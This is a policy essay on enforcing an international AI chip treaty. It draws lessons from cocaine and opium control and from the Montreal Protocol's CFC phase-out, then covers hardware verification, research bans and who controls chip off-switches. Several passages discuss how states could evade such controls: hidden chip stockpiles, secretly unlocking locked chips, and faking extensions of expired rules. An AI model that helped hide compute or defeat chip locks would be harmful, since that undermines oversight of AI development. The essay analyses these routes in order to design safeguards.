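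Nearly every country has joined both treaties, but unlicensed laboratories still produce cocaine in large quantities. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) estimates that they made about 4,100 tonnes of pure cocaine in 2024 (range 3,800 to 4,700), the most on record. Colombia alone seized about 966 tonnes, roughly 40% of the world total, as Palacios (2026) reports in *Ecuador ports and bananas fuel record global cocaine trade, UN finds*. That implies worldwide seizures of about 2,400 tonnes.

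The authorities may not have caught more than half of the supply, because the production figure is for pure cocaine, while seized cocaine is often diluted. Record seizures are also a poor sign of success, because they mostly follow production. UNODC's *Cocaine manufacture and seizures* gives a correlation of 0.95 between the two since 2005. UNODC's *Global cocaine market* estimates that the amount left for users after seizures could have quadrupled between 2015 and 2024. Purity has risen and prices have fallen, according to Cyprus Mail's *Global trade in cocaine, methamphetamine is booming* (2026), so the police have not made cocaine scarce.

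Traffickers also change their routes. In 2024 seizures fell sharply in Antwerp and Rotterdam but rose in many smaller European ports, according to UNODC's *Cocaine seizures in focus*. Palacios writes that gangs in Ecuador replace part of a load of bananas with cocaine while the truck is on its way to the port. The shipping documents stay the same, and the exporter usually does not know.

Opium production, by contrast, has fallen. Afghanistan was the world's main source until the Taliban government banned opium. Production there fell by 95% in 2023 and hasn't recovered. Other countries have increased their output, but not by enough to make up for the loss.

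Even so, buyers have been using up old stocks. In June 2026 a UNODC official expected these to last until the end of the year, with a major shortage to follow, according to CND Blog's *CND Chair’s Special Event to commemorate the International Day against Drug Abuse* (2026). She worried more that synthetic opioids would replace heroin. Some are more potent than fentanyl, and laboratories can make them without poppies.

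The Afghan ban shows that a government with firm control over a concentrated source can cut supply far more than police at distant ports can. But stocks kept the market supplied for more than three years. Petrie and Aarne expect an older AI chip to stay useful for developing the most advanced models for about as long. Even if a chip authority stopped all illegal supply, it might therefore have to wait that long for the hidden stock to lose most of its value.

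### Which lessons apply to chips?

Drug enforcement has to deal with a very large number of buyers. About 331 million people used drugs in 2024, 25 million of them cocaine, according to UN News (2026). UNODC's *World Drug Report 2026* (2026) reports that courts convicted about 2.2 million people of drug offences that year, less than 1% of the number of users. Large AI developers are much easier to count, and they need buildings, electricity and engineers. A chip authority could investigate every organisation able to train a model the size of GPT-4, which no drug agency could do with drug users.

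Drugs are also cheap to make. Cocaine often sells in Europe for at least ten times its price in Colombia, and a trafficker who sells at ten times cost can lose nine loads in ten and still break even. Smuggled H100s seem to carry a premium of only about 42%, so a chip smuggler would break even after losing about three in ten. Seizures that barely affect the cocaine trade could therefore ruin chip smugglers, unless a government covered their losses.

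A closed chip factory would also be much harder to replace than the two chemical suppliers of 1995. Other companies already made ephedrine, whereas only ASML makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. But chipmakers, like the methamphetamine laboratories, can sometimes use another process. Huawei's current AI chips are made with an older method that doesn't need those machines, although it is slower and more expensive.

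Chip smugglers have one advantage over drug smugglers, which is that a buyer of AI chips can use the hardware for years after one successful delivery. Drug users have to keep buying, so every interruption of supply reduces consumption and every new purchase is another chance to catch someone.

Bribery remains a danger even with few officials to corrupt, because each official's decision is worth more to a smuggler. A 42% premium on $300 million worth of H100s would bring a smuggler $126 million before expenses. The smuggler could offer one inspector or compliance manager more than a lifetime's salary and still make a large profit. An authority would need to have several people approve large shipments independently and to keep checking the chips after delivery.

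Temporary gains from enforcement may matter more with chips than with drugs. World computing capacity has been growing by a factor of 2.6 a year. If a developer could buy no new chips for 18 months, the time methamphetamine took to recover, it would end up with about a quarter of the capacity it would have had by keeping pace with that growth. Such a delay would help an authority keep a rival behind, but it would do less to protect a fixed training limit.

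## The phase-out of ozone-destroying chemicals

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, is the most successful worldwide ban on a traded good. It covered chemicals that industry could learn to replace, whereas drug bans struggle partly because users have no good substitute.

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are stable, non-flammable chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, car air conditioners, aerosol cans and insulating foam. Escaped CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart. This frees chlorine, which destroys the ozone that protects people from skin cancer. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned of the danger in 1974, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

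World use of CFCs fell from about 1.1 million tonnes in 1986 to about 110,000 tonnes in 2001. Legal production of CFCs for uses that release them into the air ended by 2010. In November 2026 the head of the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's United Nations office, said that countries had phased out 99.5% of ozone-destroying chemicals.

### How the phase-out worked

The American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, and a few other chemical firms made most of the rest. These firms were also the most likely to invent replacements and profit from them. By the mid-1990s carmakers had switched their air conditioners to HFC-134a, which contains no chlorine, and electronics firms had found other ways to clean circuit boards. Many substitutes weren't on sale when governments signed the treaty, but the coming ban assured companies of a market for them.

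The first version only required rich countries to halve their CFC use by 1998. Members then tightened the schedule as substitutes improved. If they can't agree unanimously, a two-thirds majority can speed up the cuts for a chemical already on the list, and the decision binds everyone. CoCom, by contrast, needed every member's consent to change a limit. The final schedule for the main CFCs gave developing countries much longer:

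| Cut from the baseline | Rich countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 1989 | 1999 |
| 50% | | 2005 |
| 75% | 1994 | |
| 85% | | 2007 |
| 100%, with a few exemptions | 1996 | 2010 |

Developing countries also received money. China and India stayed out of the treaty until rich countries agreed in 1990 to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra cost of switching to substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. In 1999 the fund's committee promised China $150 million and India $82 million to end their CFC production in stages. Members still contribute. In November 2026 they agreed on a budget of $695 million for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million left over from earlier years, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

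### The black market of the 1990s

The difference in deadlines made smuggling profitable. From 1996 rich countries banned most production and import of new CFCs, while factories in China and India could still make them legally. Russia missed its deadline and kept producing them. Millions of American cars had air conditioners that ran on CFC-12, and refilling one was cheaper than converting it.

American taxes had made smuggling profitable even before the ban. The tax on CFC-12 rose from $1.37 a pound in 1990 to $5.35 in 1995, or about $160 on a 30-pound cylinder. The gas cost roughly $2 a pound abroad. A smuggler who evaded the tax but charged the price a legal importer needed to cover it therefore earned a markup of about 270%. On these figures, the smuggler could lose nearly three in four shipments and still break even.

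Customs officials in Miami ranked CFCs second to cocaine by value among goods smuggled through the port. The United Nations Environment Programme later estimated that illegal sales made up 12% to 20% of world trade in ozone-destroying chemicals by 1996. Both claims are rough because nobody could count the shipments that got through.

Most smuggling methods relied on the remaining legal trade in CFCs. Importers could still bring in recycled CFCs, so smugglers labelled new gas as used, a claim that chemical tests couldn't easily disprove. Others relabelled cylinders as a permitted refrigerant or hid illegal cylinders behind legal ones. Some declared that a cargo was passing through the United States to Latin America, then sold it in Florida.

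American customs, tax and environmental investigators began working together on these cases in 1994. In the largest case, a federal court fined Refrigeration USA, a Florida company, about $37 million in 1997 over some 4,000 tons of CFC-12.

Prosecutions made smuggling riskier, but the trade probably shrank mainly because it lost its customers and suppliers. Drivers scrapped their old cars and new ones used HFC-134a, so CFC smugglers, unlike drug dealers, weren't gaining new users to replace those who stopped buying. Donor governments paid Russia to close its CFC plants at the end of 2000. The treaty's members also agreed in 1997 to license all imports and exports, which let officials compare one country's export records with another's import records. The decline was slow, and in 2006 the United Nations Environment Programme still estimated an illegal trade of 7,000 to 14,000 tonnes of CFCs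 a year.

### The CFC that declined too slowly

The most serious known breach concerned CFC-11, which manufacturers used to make insulating foam. Old foam in buildings and refrigerators leaks the gas for decades, so some emissions were bound to continue after production stopped. Scientists can estimate the total from the air alone:

emissions = amount destroyed − fall in the atmosphere's stock.

In the mid-2000s the atmosphere held about 5.6 million tonnes of CFC-11. Roughly one part in 57, or 98,000 tonnes, broke down each year. The stock was falling by only about 48,000 tonnes a year, so around 50,000 tonnes must have been entering the air each year.

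Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) used more detailed models in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* to estimate that global CFC-11 emissions averaged 54,000 tonnes a year from 2002 to 2012 and 67,000 from 2014 to 2016. The estimated increase was 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006.

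Slower destruction in the stratosphere could also have kept the gas in the air, and Montzka and colleagues accepted that changes in air circulation might account for up to half of the apparent rise. Two other measurements pointed to new emissions. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by 50%, as it would if someone in the north were releasing more gas. After 2012, when autumn air at the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii contained extra CFC-11, it also contained more of other industrial gases, particularly those that eastern Asia emits in large amounts.

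Leaks from old foam were an unlikely explanation, because the leak rate would have had to double in 15 years. Montzka and his colleagues concluded that somebody was probably making CFC-11 again.

Within weeks of the paper's publication, reporters from the New York Times and investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaigning organisation, found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11. The agency named 18 companies in ten provinces. The chemical was cheaper than the legal alternatives, and buyers knew where to get it.

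These visits proved that factories were using the gas but couldn't show how much. Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) estimated the amount in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, using measurements from stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China* reports that pollution drifting over both stations caused spikes of CFC-11 that grew after 2012. The researchers used weather models to work out where the air had been. They traced the increase mainly to Shandong, Hebei and the surrounding provinces, according to Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*.

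Eastern China was emitting about 7,000 tonnes a year more than before 2013, or 40% to 60% of the global rise. Chemistry World calls this share a minimum. Nobody has located the rest because monitoring stations don't sample the air over large regions closely enough.

China inspected factories in 2018 and 2019 and closed some illegal plants. Its inspectors found far less production than the measurements implied, but emissions still fell. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park, Western and colleagues, 2021) reports that the region's emissions were back to their earlier level of about 5,000 tonnes a year in 2019. Global emissions dropped by 18,000 tonnes, or 26%, between 2018 and 2019. Eastern China accounted for roughly 60% of that drop, with a wide margin of error, so producers or users elsewhere had probably stopped too.

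### How much cheating did the treaty survive?

The extra 13,000 tonnes emitted each year equalled about 4% of the world's annual CFC-11 emissions at their peak in the late 1980s. Illegal production was larger than these extra emissions because most of the gas stays in the foam at first. Production estimates for 2013 to 2018 range from 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year, whereas legal production in developing countries had peaked below 50,000. The illegal industry may therefore have been as large as the legal one that the Multilateral Fund had paid to close.

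The 2018 paper appeared about five years after the extra emissions began, and emissions fell sharply roughly a year later. A few years of extra gas do limited harm to the ozone layer if production then stops. The same delay would defeat a limit on AI training, because a hidden site with 10,000 H100s could complete six runs of 10^26 FLOP in five years.

The ozone layer is still recovering. The 2022 scientific assessment projected a return to 1980 levels by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The full text of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China* that China's emissions of CFC-12, another important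 CFC, have continued to fall, which is newer evidence that the country is keeping to the ban on it.

A legal exemption may now matter more than the cheating. The treaty doesn't restrict ozone-destroying chemicals used as feedstocks, which are ingredients for making other chemicals. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) explains that the treaty's drafters assumed only 0.5% would leak. They also expected feedstock use to decline, but it grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). The leaks now come to about 3.6% of production and could delay the ozone layer's recovery in the middle latitudes by seven years. An AI treaty that exempted small clusters or certain kinds of work would run a similar risk if those uses grew faster than its drafters expected.

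### Evidence that crosses borders

China couldn't keep its CFC-11 emissions secret because the wind carried the gas to South Korea, Japan and Hawaii, where scientists could measure it without inspectors or informants in China and without permission. Scientists could also estimate the world total without relying on government reports, so they detected a breach before they knew where it was.

The Conversation (2019) noted weaknesses in the global network for detecting regional emissions. In November 2026 the treaty's members discussed new stations, particularly in the Global South, but couldn't agree on how host countries would operate them. The Ozone Secretariat also reports an unexplained gap between declared and measured emissions of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas. In response, members encouraged governments to share their measurements voluntarily and asked for more research.

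A hidden computer releases nothing that a foreign station can sample, and a small site's heat and power use look like those of an ordinary business. An authority could get closer to the CFC method by comparing factory output with its register of chips, which would show how many chips were missing but not where they were. This check would be less reliable than sampling the atmosphere, because people can falsify a factory's records.

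A laboratory might also expose itself by releasing a model that its declared chips couldn't have trained. But a secret project could keep its model private, and outsiders might not be able to tell extra computing power from a better algorithm.

### Making it costly to stay out

A country outside the Montreal Protocol could have kept using cheap CFCs while everyone else paid to protect the ozone layer. To discourage this, the treaty restricted trade. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. That year they also began to ban imports of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. A non-member could avoid these restrictions by proving that it obeyed the same limits.

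Suppose that obeying the treaty costs a country *c*, and that losing all its foreign trade in these goods would cost it *L*. If members make up a share *s* of the world market, staying out costs about *sL*. Joining pays when

*s* > *c* / *L*.

If *c* is 1 and *L* is 4, for example, a country gains by joining once members make up more than a quarter of the market. Each new member increases what the others lose by staying out. The Montreal Protocol couldn't take effect until its members accounted for two thirds of world consumption, so the pressure to join was strong from the start. The economist Scott Barrett argues that the trade ban is the main reason the agreement held together, because it made countries want to join once enough others had.

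South Korea, which exported refrigerators and cars, joined in 1992. Taiwan couldn't join as a state, but it followed the rules to protect its exports. The threat was believable partly because members would have lost little by carrying it out. They made most of the world's CFCs and could buy refrigerators from one another.

The ban put less pressure on China and India, which had huge domestic markets and low CFC use per person. They joined only after rich countries offered money. Every country in the United Nations eventually joined, so the ban no longer applied to any of them.

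### Could access to chips do the same?

The draft AI treaty's embargo on outsiders would be much harsher, so *L* would be large for almost every country. A small country with no hope of building the most capable AI would give up little by joining, so access to members' chips could easily persuade it.

For a great power, *c* could be larger than *L*. Giving up CFCs meant buying a different refrigerant, and no country became stronger than its neighbours by keeping the old one. But a government that expects advanced AI to decide wars or dominate the economy might accept years of embargo to build it first. In that case, no number of members would make joining worthwhile. *L* would also shrink as the country built up its own chip industry, as China is doing, and the embargo would give it a reason to do so faster.

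Access to chips is also a dangerous reward. A developing country that received equipment for making CFC-free refrigerators could do little else with it. A country that receives AI chips gains some of the capability that the treaty is meant to limit, and it could join, stockpile chips and then leave. Inspectors would have to monitor the chips for as long as they remained useful. Renting members time on the chips would avoid this, but members would then depend on whoever ran the data centres. Outsiders might also suspect that members were withholding chips to stay ahead of them, whereas refusing to sell CFCs could hardly have raised that suspicion.

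The closest equivalent to a substitute refrigerant would be a chip with a working lock that could still do all the permitted work. If the lock added little to the price, manufacturers could support a ban on unlocked chips and sell replacements, much as DuPont did with refrigerants. Most companies would probably accept the locked chips. But a government that wanted to do forbidden training would still want unlocked ones, whereas a driver whose car was built for HFC-134a had no reason to want CFC-12, because the new gas cooled the car just as well.

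## Whether the authority itself would last

The Montreal Protocol has lasted nearly 40 years because its members gain more by staying than by leaving. An authority over chips could lose its members' support if one of them secretly pulled ahead in AI, or if better algorithms made its limits on computing ineffective. The people who ran it could also use their control of the chips against everyone else.

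### When cheating pays

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, treat the choice as a game between two great powers. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each of them. If either breaks it, both race to build the most advanced AI. Winning the race is worth *W* and losing is worth nothing. There is also a probability *d* that the race ends in catastrophe for both, such as a war or AI that nobody can control. If the first to cheat would win with probability *s*, it gains by complying as long as

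1 > *W* × (1 − *d*) × *s*.

The value of *s* depends on how quickly the other side notices and reacts. It stays near 50% if the reaction is instant, but rises towards 100% with a long secret head start.

In Aarne and Petrie's main example, *W* is 1.5 and *d* is 10%, so cheating is worthwhile only with at least a 74% chance of winning. If *W* is 2, that threshold falls to 56%, though a 33% risk of catastrophe would raise it to 75%. They accept that *W* could be as high as 10 for a government that values territory and resources in proportion to their size. With a 10% risk of catastrophe, such a government would race for a one-in-nine chance of winning, and no inspector could react fast enough to deter it.

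The model treats losing to a rival as no better than catastrophe, which Aarne and Petrie concede is unrealistic. If losing were worth 0.3, the 74% in the main example would fall to 68%. A country that is already ahead is also harder to persuade. With an 80% chance of winning, it would prefer the agreement only if it put the risk of catastrophe above 17% or its rival offered concessions.

The condition also assumes that the other side is complying. Suppose a government thinks there is a probability *q* that its rival is already cheating. If it complies and is wrong about its rival, it starts the race behind, whereas if both cheat the race is even. Writing *R* for *W* × (1 − *d*), it does better by complying while

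(1 − *q*) + *qR*(1 − *s*) > (1 − *q*)*Rs* + *qR*/2.

With the values from the main example and *s* at 60%, the government keeps complying until its suspicion reaches 58%. If *s* is 70%, it cheats once its suspicion reaches 17%. The agreement could therefore collapse even though both governments wanted to keep it and neither had broken it. A few hundred thousand unaccounted-for chips might create that much suspicion.

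### Why arms control is rare

Inspections could reduce both the suspicion and the head start, but governments often refuse them. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) points out that countries spent about 2.2% of the world's output on their armed forces in 2016, although rivals could often keep the same balance of power more cheaply by agreeing to arm less. Fear of secret cheating doesn't fully explain why such agreements are rare, because a country could prove its honesty by letting inspectors in.

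Coe and Vaynman argue that inspectors learn too much. An inspector who confirms that a base has no forbidden weapons also learns how to attack it. A workable deal must give inspectors enough access to catch cheating without making the inspected country easier to defeat, and sometimes no level of access meets both conditions.

They find this problem in three arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's arming in the past two centuries. Iraq obstructed inspectors after the Gulf War because it believed the United States would use their findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, France wanted inspections to make sure Germany stayed weak, but Britain feared that inspectors would discover its own weaknesses. The most successful agreement of that period limited large warships, which spies could count from outside. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons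 that each side could monitor by itself.

A deal without inspections can work if

chance of exposure × value of avoiding an arms race ≥ expected gain from cheating − cost of cheating.

This leaves out the discount that Coe and Vaynman apply to future gains. In their model, a successful weapons programme always becomes known. If a programme has a 10% chance of succeeding in a given period, and spies have a 20% chance of noticing one that hasn't succeeded, the chance of exposure is 10% + 20% × 90% = 28%. Successfully training an AI model might not reveal the programme, in which case the chance of exposure would be only the spies' 20%.

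An agreement that limited only sites with 100,000 H100s or more could work like the warship limits, because such sites are hard to hide from satellites. A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would require inspectors to enter much smaller buildings, including military ones. A low ceiling therefore makes the agreement harder to negotiate and enforce.

### Checking chips without learning their secrets

Petrie and colleagues hope to ease this problem using the second processor they would seal in with each AI chip. During a large training run, these processors would exchange encrypted, signed records of what their chips had done. They would combine the records into a single statement that the run stayed below the limit, and the inspector would see only that statement.

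Both sides would have to trust the processor. If they couldn't agree on a design, Aarne and Petrie suggest that each side could build its own. Every device would then contain both processors and lock if their results differed. They also propose that inspectors take one finished device in every thousand at random and examine it closely. The chance of catching at least one of *n* altered devices is 1 − 0.999^*n*, or 63% for a thousand devices and more than 99.9% for 10,000, provided the examiners can recognise an altered device.

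In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) argues that new tools could make AI rules credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) is less confident, because even short statements could reveal how often a laboratory trains models or how often its chips break down, especially if a rival combined them with satellite pictures and hiring records. The rival could also store the statements and analyze them later with better AI. A country that feared this would share less, which would give its rival more doubts and a reason to demand more access.

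Daley reports that researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow tasks, but not in a whole inspection system facing a hostile state. He wants experts to test the possible systems jointly before governments settle their negotiating positions. The tests would show what each system detects, how much it leaks after repeated questions, and whether its warnings come early enough.

Governments would still have to decide how much doubt to accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgments. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the ones that would have required inspections.

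### The same model with fewer chips

Even if every government complied, the limit on training would become less effective as algorithms improved. If the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of *g* each year, training that takes *C* operations today will take *C* / *g*^*t* after *t* years.

| Yearly improvement | What 10^24 FLOP of today's training would take in five years | Time on 16 H100s | Years until a legal run of 10^24 FLOP matches a run of 10^26 today |
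|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 × 10^22 FLOP | 8 weeks | 6.6 |
| 3 times | 4 × 10^21 FLOP | 1 week | 4.2 |
| 6 times | 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP | 6 hours | 2.6 |

Under the draft treaty, nobody would have to declare a cluster of 16 H100s. At the fastest rate in the table, even a home computer with a tenth to a third of an H100's capacity could do the training in 11 to 37 days if it had enough memory.

CoCom could raise its limits when ordinary computers reached them, but this authority would have to lower its own. It would soon be looking for sites well below the size at which enforcement breaks down.

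Scher and colleagues assume a threefold improvement each year, based on a 2024 study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the necessary computation in the study halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold improvement each year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) rounds the range to between two and six.

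Other estimates are higher. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a rate of about six for modern models, and Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, found estimates ranging from three to 60. The estimates vary partly because progress is hard to measure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models trained with similar amounts of computation, and its estimates of the yearly gain in capability differed by a factor of 16.

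If a treaty's ceiling stopped training runs from growing, efficiency might also improve more slowly than it has in the past. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that two changes could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023. One was the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the other was a better balance between model size and the amount of data. The benefit of both depends on the scale of training, so much of the measured progress may have come from the growth of training runs.

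But progress can also come suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2, about as much as two years of ordinary progress. An authority might learn of the next such discovery only after someone had used it.

### A ban on research

The drafters would therefore ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or makes the treaty harder to verify. They admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but see no other way to keep the ceiling useful. They expect the ban to affect only thousands or tens of thousands of people, because few others have the skills to advance the most capable systems.

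*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures that could support such a ban, including rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, search warrants and police stings. Companies might also have to accept resident auditors, monitoring software on employees' computers, and reviews of papers before publication. Scher notes that some measures may prove undesirable.

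Small experiments would be very hard to find. About half of the innovations behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100 chips or their equivalent to develop. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers would eventually need more chips, which would make them easier to notice.

Scher guesses that a ban would reduce research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, mainly because most people and companies obey the law. If progress slowed in proportion, training efficiency that now triples each year would grow by 12% a year at the 10% level of research. It would then be 42 years before a legal run of 10^24 FLOP could match a run of 10^26 today. Progress might slow much less, however, because the remaining researchers could concentrate on the best ideas.

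AI systems that can do research themselves would be a bigger problem. They are easy to copy, and they have no colleagues who might report them. Barnett argues that governments must stop AI development before anyone builds such a system, because a model that takes 10,000 chips to train may need only a few to run. Even if its owners deleted it, they couldn't prove to other countries that no copies remained.

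The authority could check for illegal research by giving the same test each year to new models trained within the limit. If scores rose and the developers claimed to have used only approved methods, inspectors would have a reason to investigate. Secret developers wouldn't submit their models, though, so steady scores wouldn't prove that the ban was working.

The ban would also change the kind of authority members were accepting. Inspectors who began by counting chips in large buildings would now question researchers about their ideas and read their notes. Because discoveries in mathematics or computer science can be useful for both permitted and forbidden AI, some scientists would avoid subjects they might be imprisoned for studying.

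### Power over every data centre

In 2006 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the name "singleton" to a world order in which a single decision-making agency at the top can prevent any threat to its supremacy. A singleton could be a democracy or a dictatorship. It might solve problems that rival states can't, but if it became oppressive, no outside power could correct it. A hardware authority would have much narrower powers than a world government, but if banks, factories and armies came to depend on AI, the authority could subdue a country by switching off its AI chips.

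In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argued that totalitarian states have tended to weaken when new leaders took over and when their people could see that life was better elsewhere. A world government would remove that comparison. Caplan put the chance of a totalitarian world government that lasts a thousand years at 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and at 25% if it falls to one. These are guesses, but the difference between them shows how important he thought it was to have countries outside the regime.

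*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that would-be dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. AI could replace many of them, and a few people with exclusive access to the most capable systems might then seize power. An authority that decided who could use advanced AI could give itself that access.

Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous. They expect a private company to build superintelligence with little public oversight, which could leave one to ten people in control of it. Their treaty would stop anyone from building it.

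This reply is more convincing the closer superintelligence is. If developers are about to build it, the authority may be the smaller danger. If they are decades away, the world would have created a powerful authority long before it needed one. The reply also assumes that the treaty would bind the governments in charge. If the United States and China agreed to exempt a joint project, the other members could not stop them by a vote.

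Aarne and Petrie would use the chips themselves to limit the authority's power. The controls would apply only to specialised AI chips, not to phones or personal computers. Small clusters could run anything, and the authority could never withdraw permission for certain work it had already approved, such as running a safe model. They compare this to a bill of rights but think it would be very difficult to build into early versions.

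### Who holds the keys?

If *k* out of *n* states must sign a new rule before the chips accept it, any *k* of them can impose a rule on the rest, and any *n* − *k* + 1 can block one. Raising *k* makes abuse harder but deadlock more likely. A government judging a design could ask what it could do if the others used the chips against it.

| Who decides | Danger this lessens | Danger this increases |
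|---|---|---|
| One state | Deadlock, because it can change a limit at once | Abuse, and other countries leaving to make their own chips |
| A council of two powers, each with a veto | One power using the chips against the other | Deadlock while algorithms improve, and collusion against everyone else |
| A quorum that signs the chips' rules | Control by one government, and sudden withdrawal | A large lead for a member that secretly unlocks its chips |
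| An international operator that several states can halt | Abuse by the operator | Mistaken shutdowns and blackmail |
| Nobody; the chips report but don't lock | Abuse of an off-switch | A sudden race if the agreement breaks down |

A single state could act fastest, but Washington's repeated reversals on chip exports suggest that its customers could not rely on it much. The draft treaty's council avoids that problem by requiring both American and Chinese consent, but this revives the argument over vetoes that divided the United States and the Soviet Union during the Baruch Plan talks. If algorithms improved and only one power wanted to lower the computing ceiling, the other could block the change.

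Aarne and Petrie describe the quorum in the most detail. Several major states would each hold a key, and chips would accept new rules only if every one of those states had signed them. Each set of rules would expire after, say, three months, so that nobody could keep using an old version. No government could leave overnight, because it couldn't rewrite the rules on its own chips. It would have to break the chips' locks or build new chips without locks, which would give the other states time to react.

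Expiry dates also create a danger. A state might secretly find a flaw that let it unlock its own chips and then refuse to sign the next set of rules, so that everyone else's chips stopped while its own kept running. Aarne and Petrie think this possibility alone could keep important states from joining.

One remedy is to require fewer states' signatures to extend the old rules. But if one signature were enough, a state could publicly agree to stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones in some of its data centres. Requiring a majority would make this harder, although with only three key-holders, two could together coerce the third. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each state's key in a device that won't sign two conflicting sets of rules, but nobody has yet worked out the details.

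States could instead share control over a narrower decision. Belfield mentions chips that need several signatures before they begin a very large training run, so a refusal would stop new models without shutting down existing services. Alternatively, a chip could run if any one of several major states licensed it. A country would then lose its computers only if all of those states refused, but a smuggler could run chips with a licence from just one friendly government.

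The fourth design in the table, which appeared in 2026, puts most advanced computing at a few sites under an international organisation. A minority of its members, perhaps 30%, could switch the chips off remotely even if the organisation objected. The sites would be far from cities, so that states could destroy them as a last resort.

The 30% threshold is a compromise between acting too rarely and acting too often. Suppose ten members each have a 2% chance of wrongly demanding a shutdown in a given year. If any one of them could halt the system, the yearly chance of a mistaken shutdown would be 18%. If three had to agree, it would be about 0.1%. Now suppose the organisation did abuse its power, and each member had a 50% chance of being willing to act. Three or more would be willing 94.5% of the time, but all ten would be willing only 0.1% of the time.

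These figures assume that members decide independently, but allies usually act together. An alliance with three of the ten votes could threaten to switch off the world's most advanced AI whenever it wanted a concession, and members who feared this would have a reason to keep some chips of their own.
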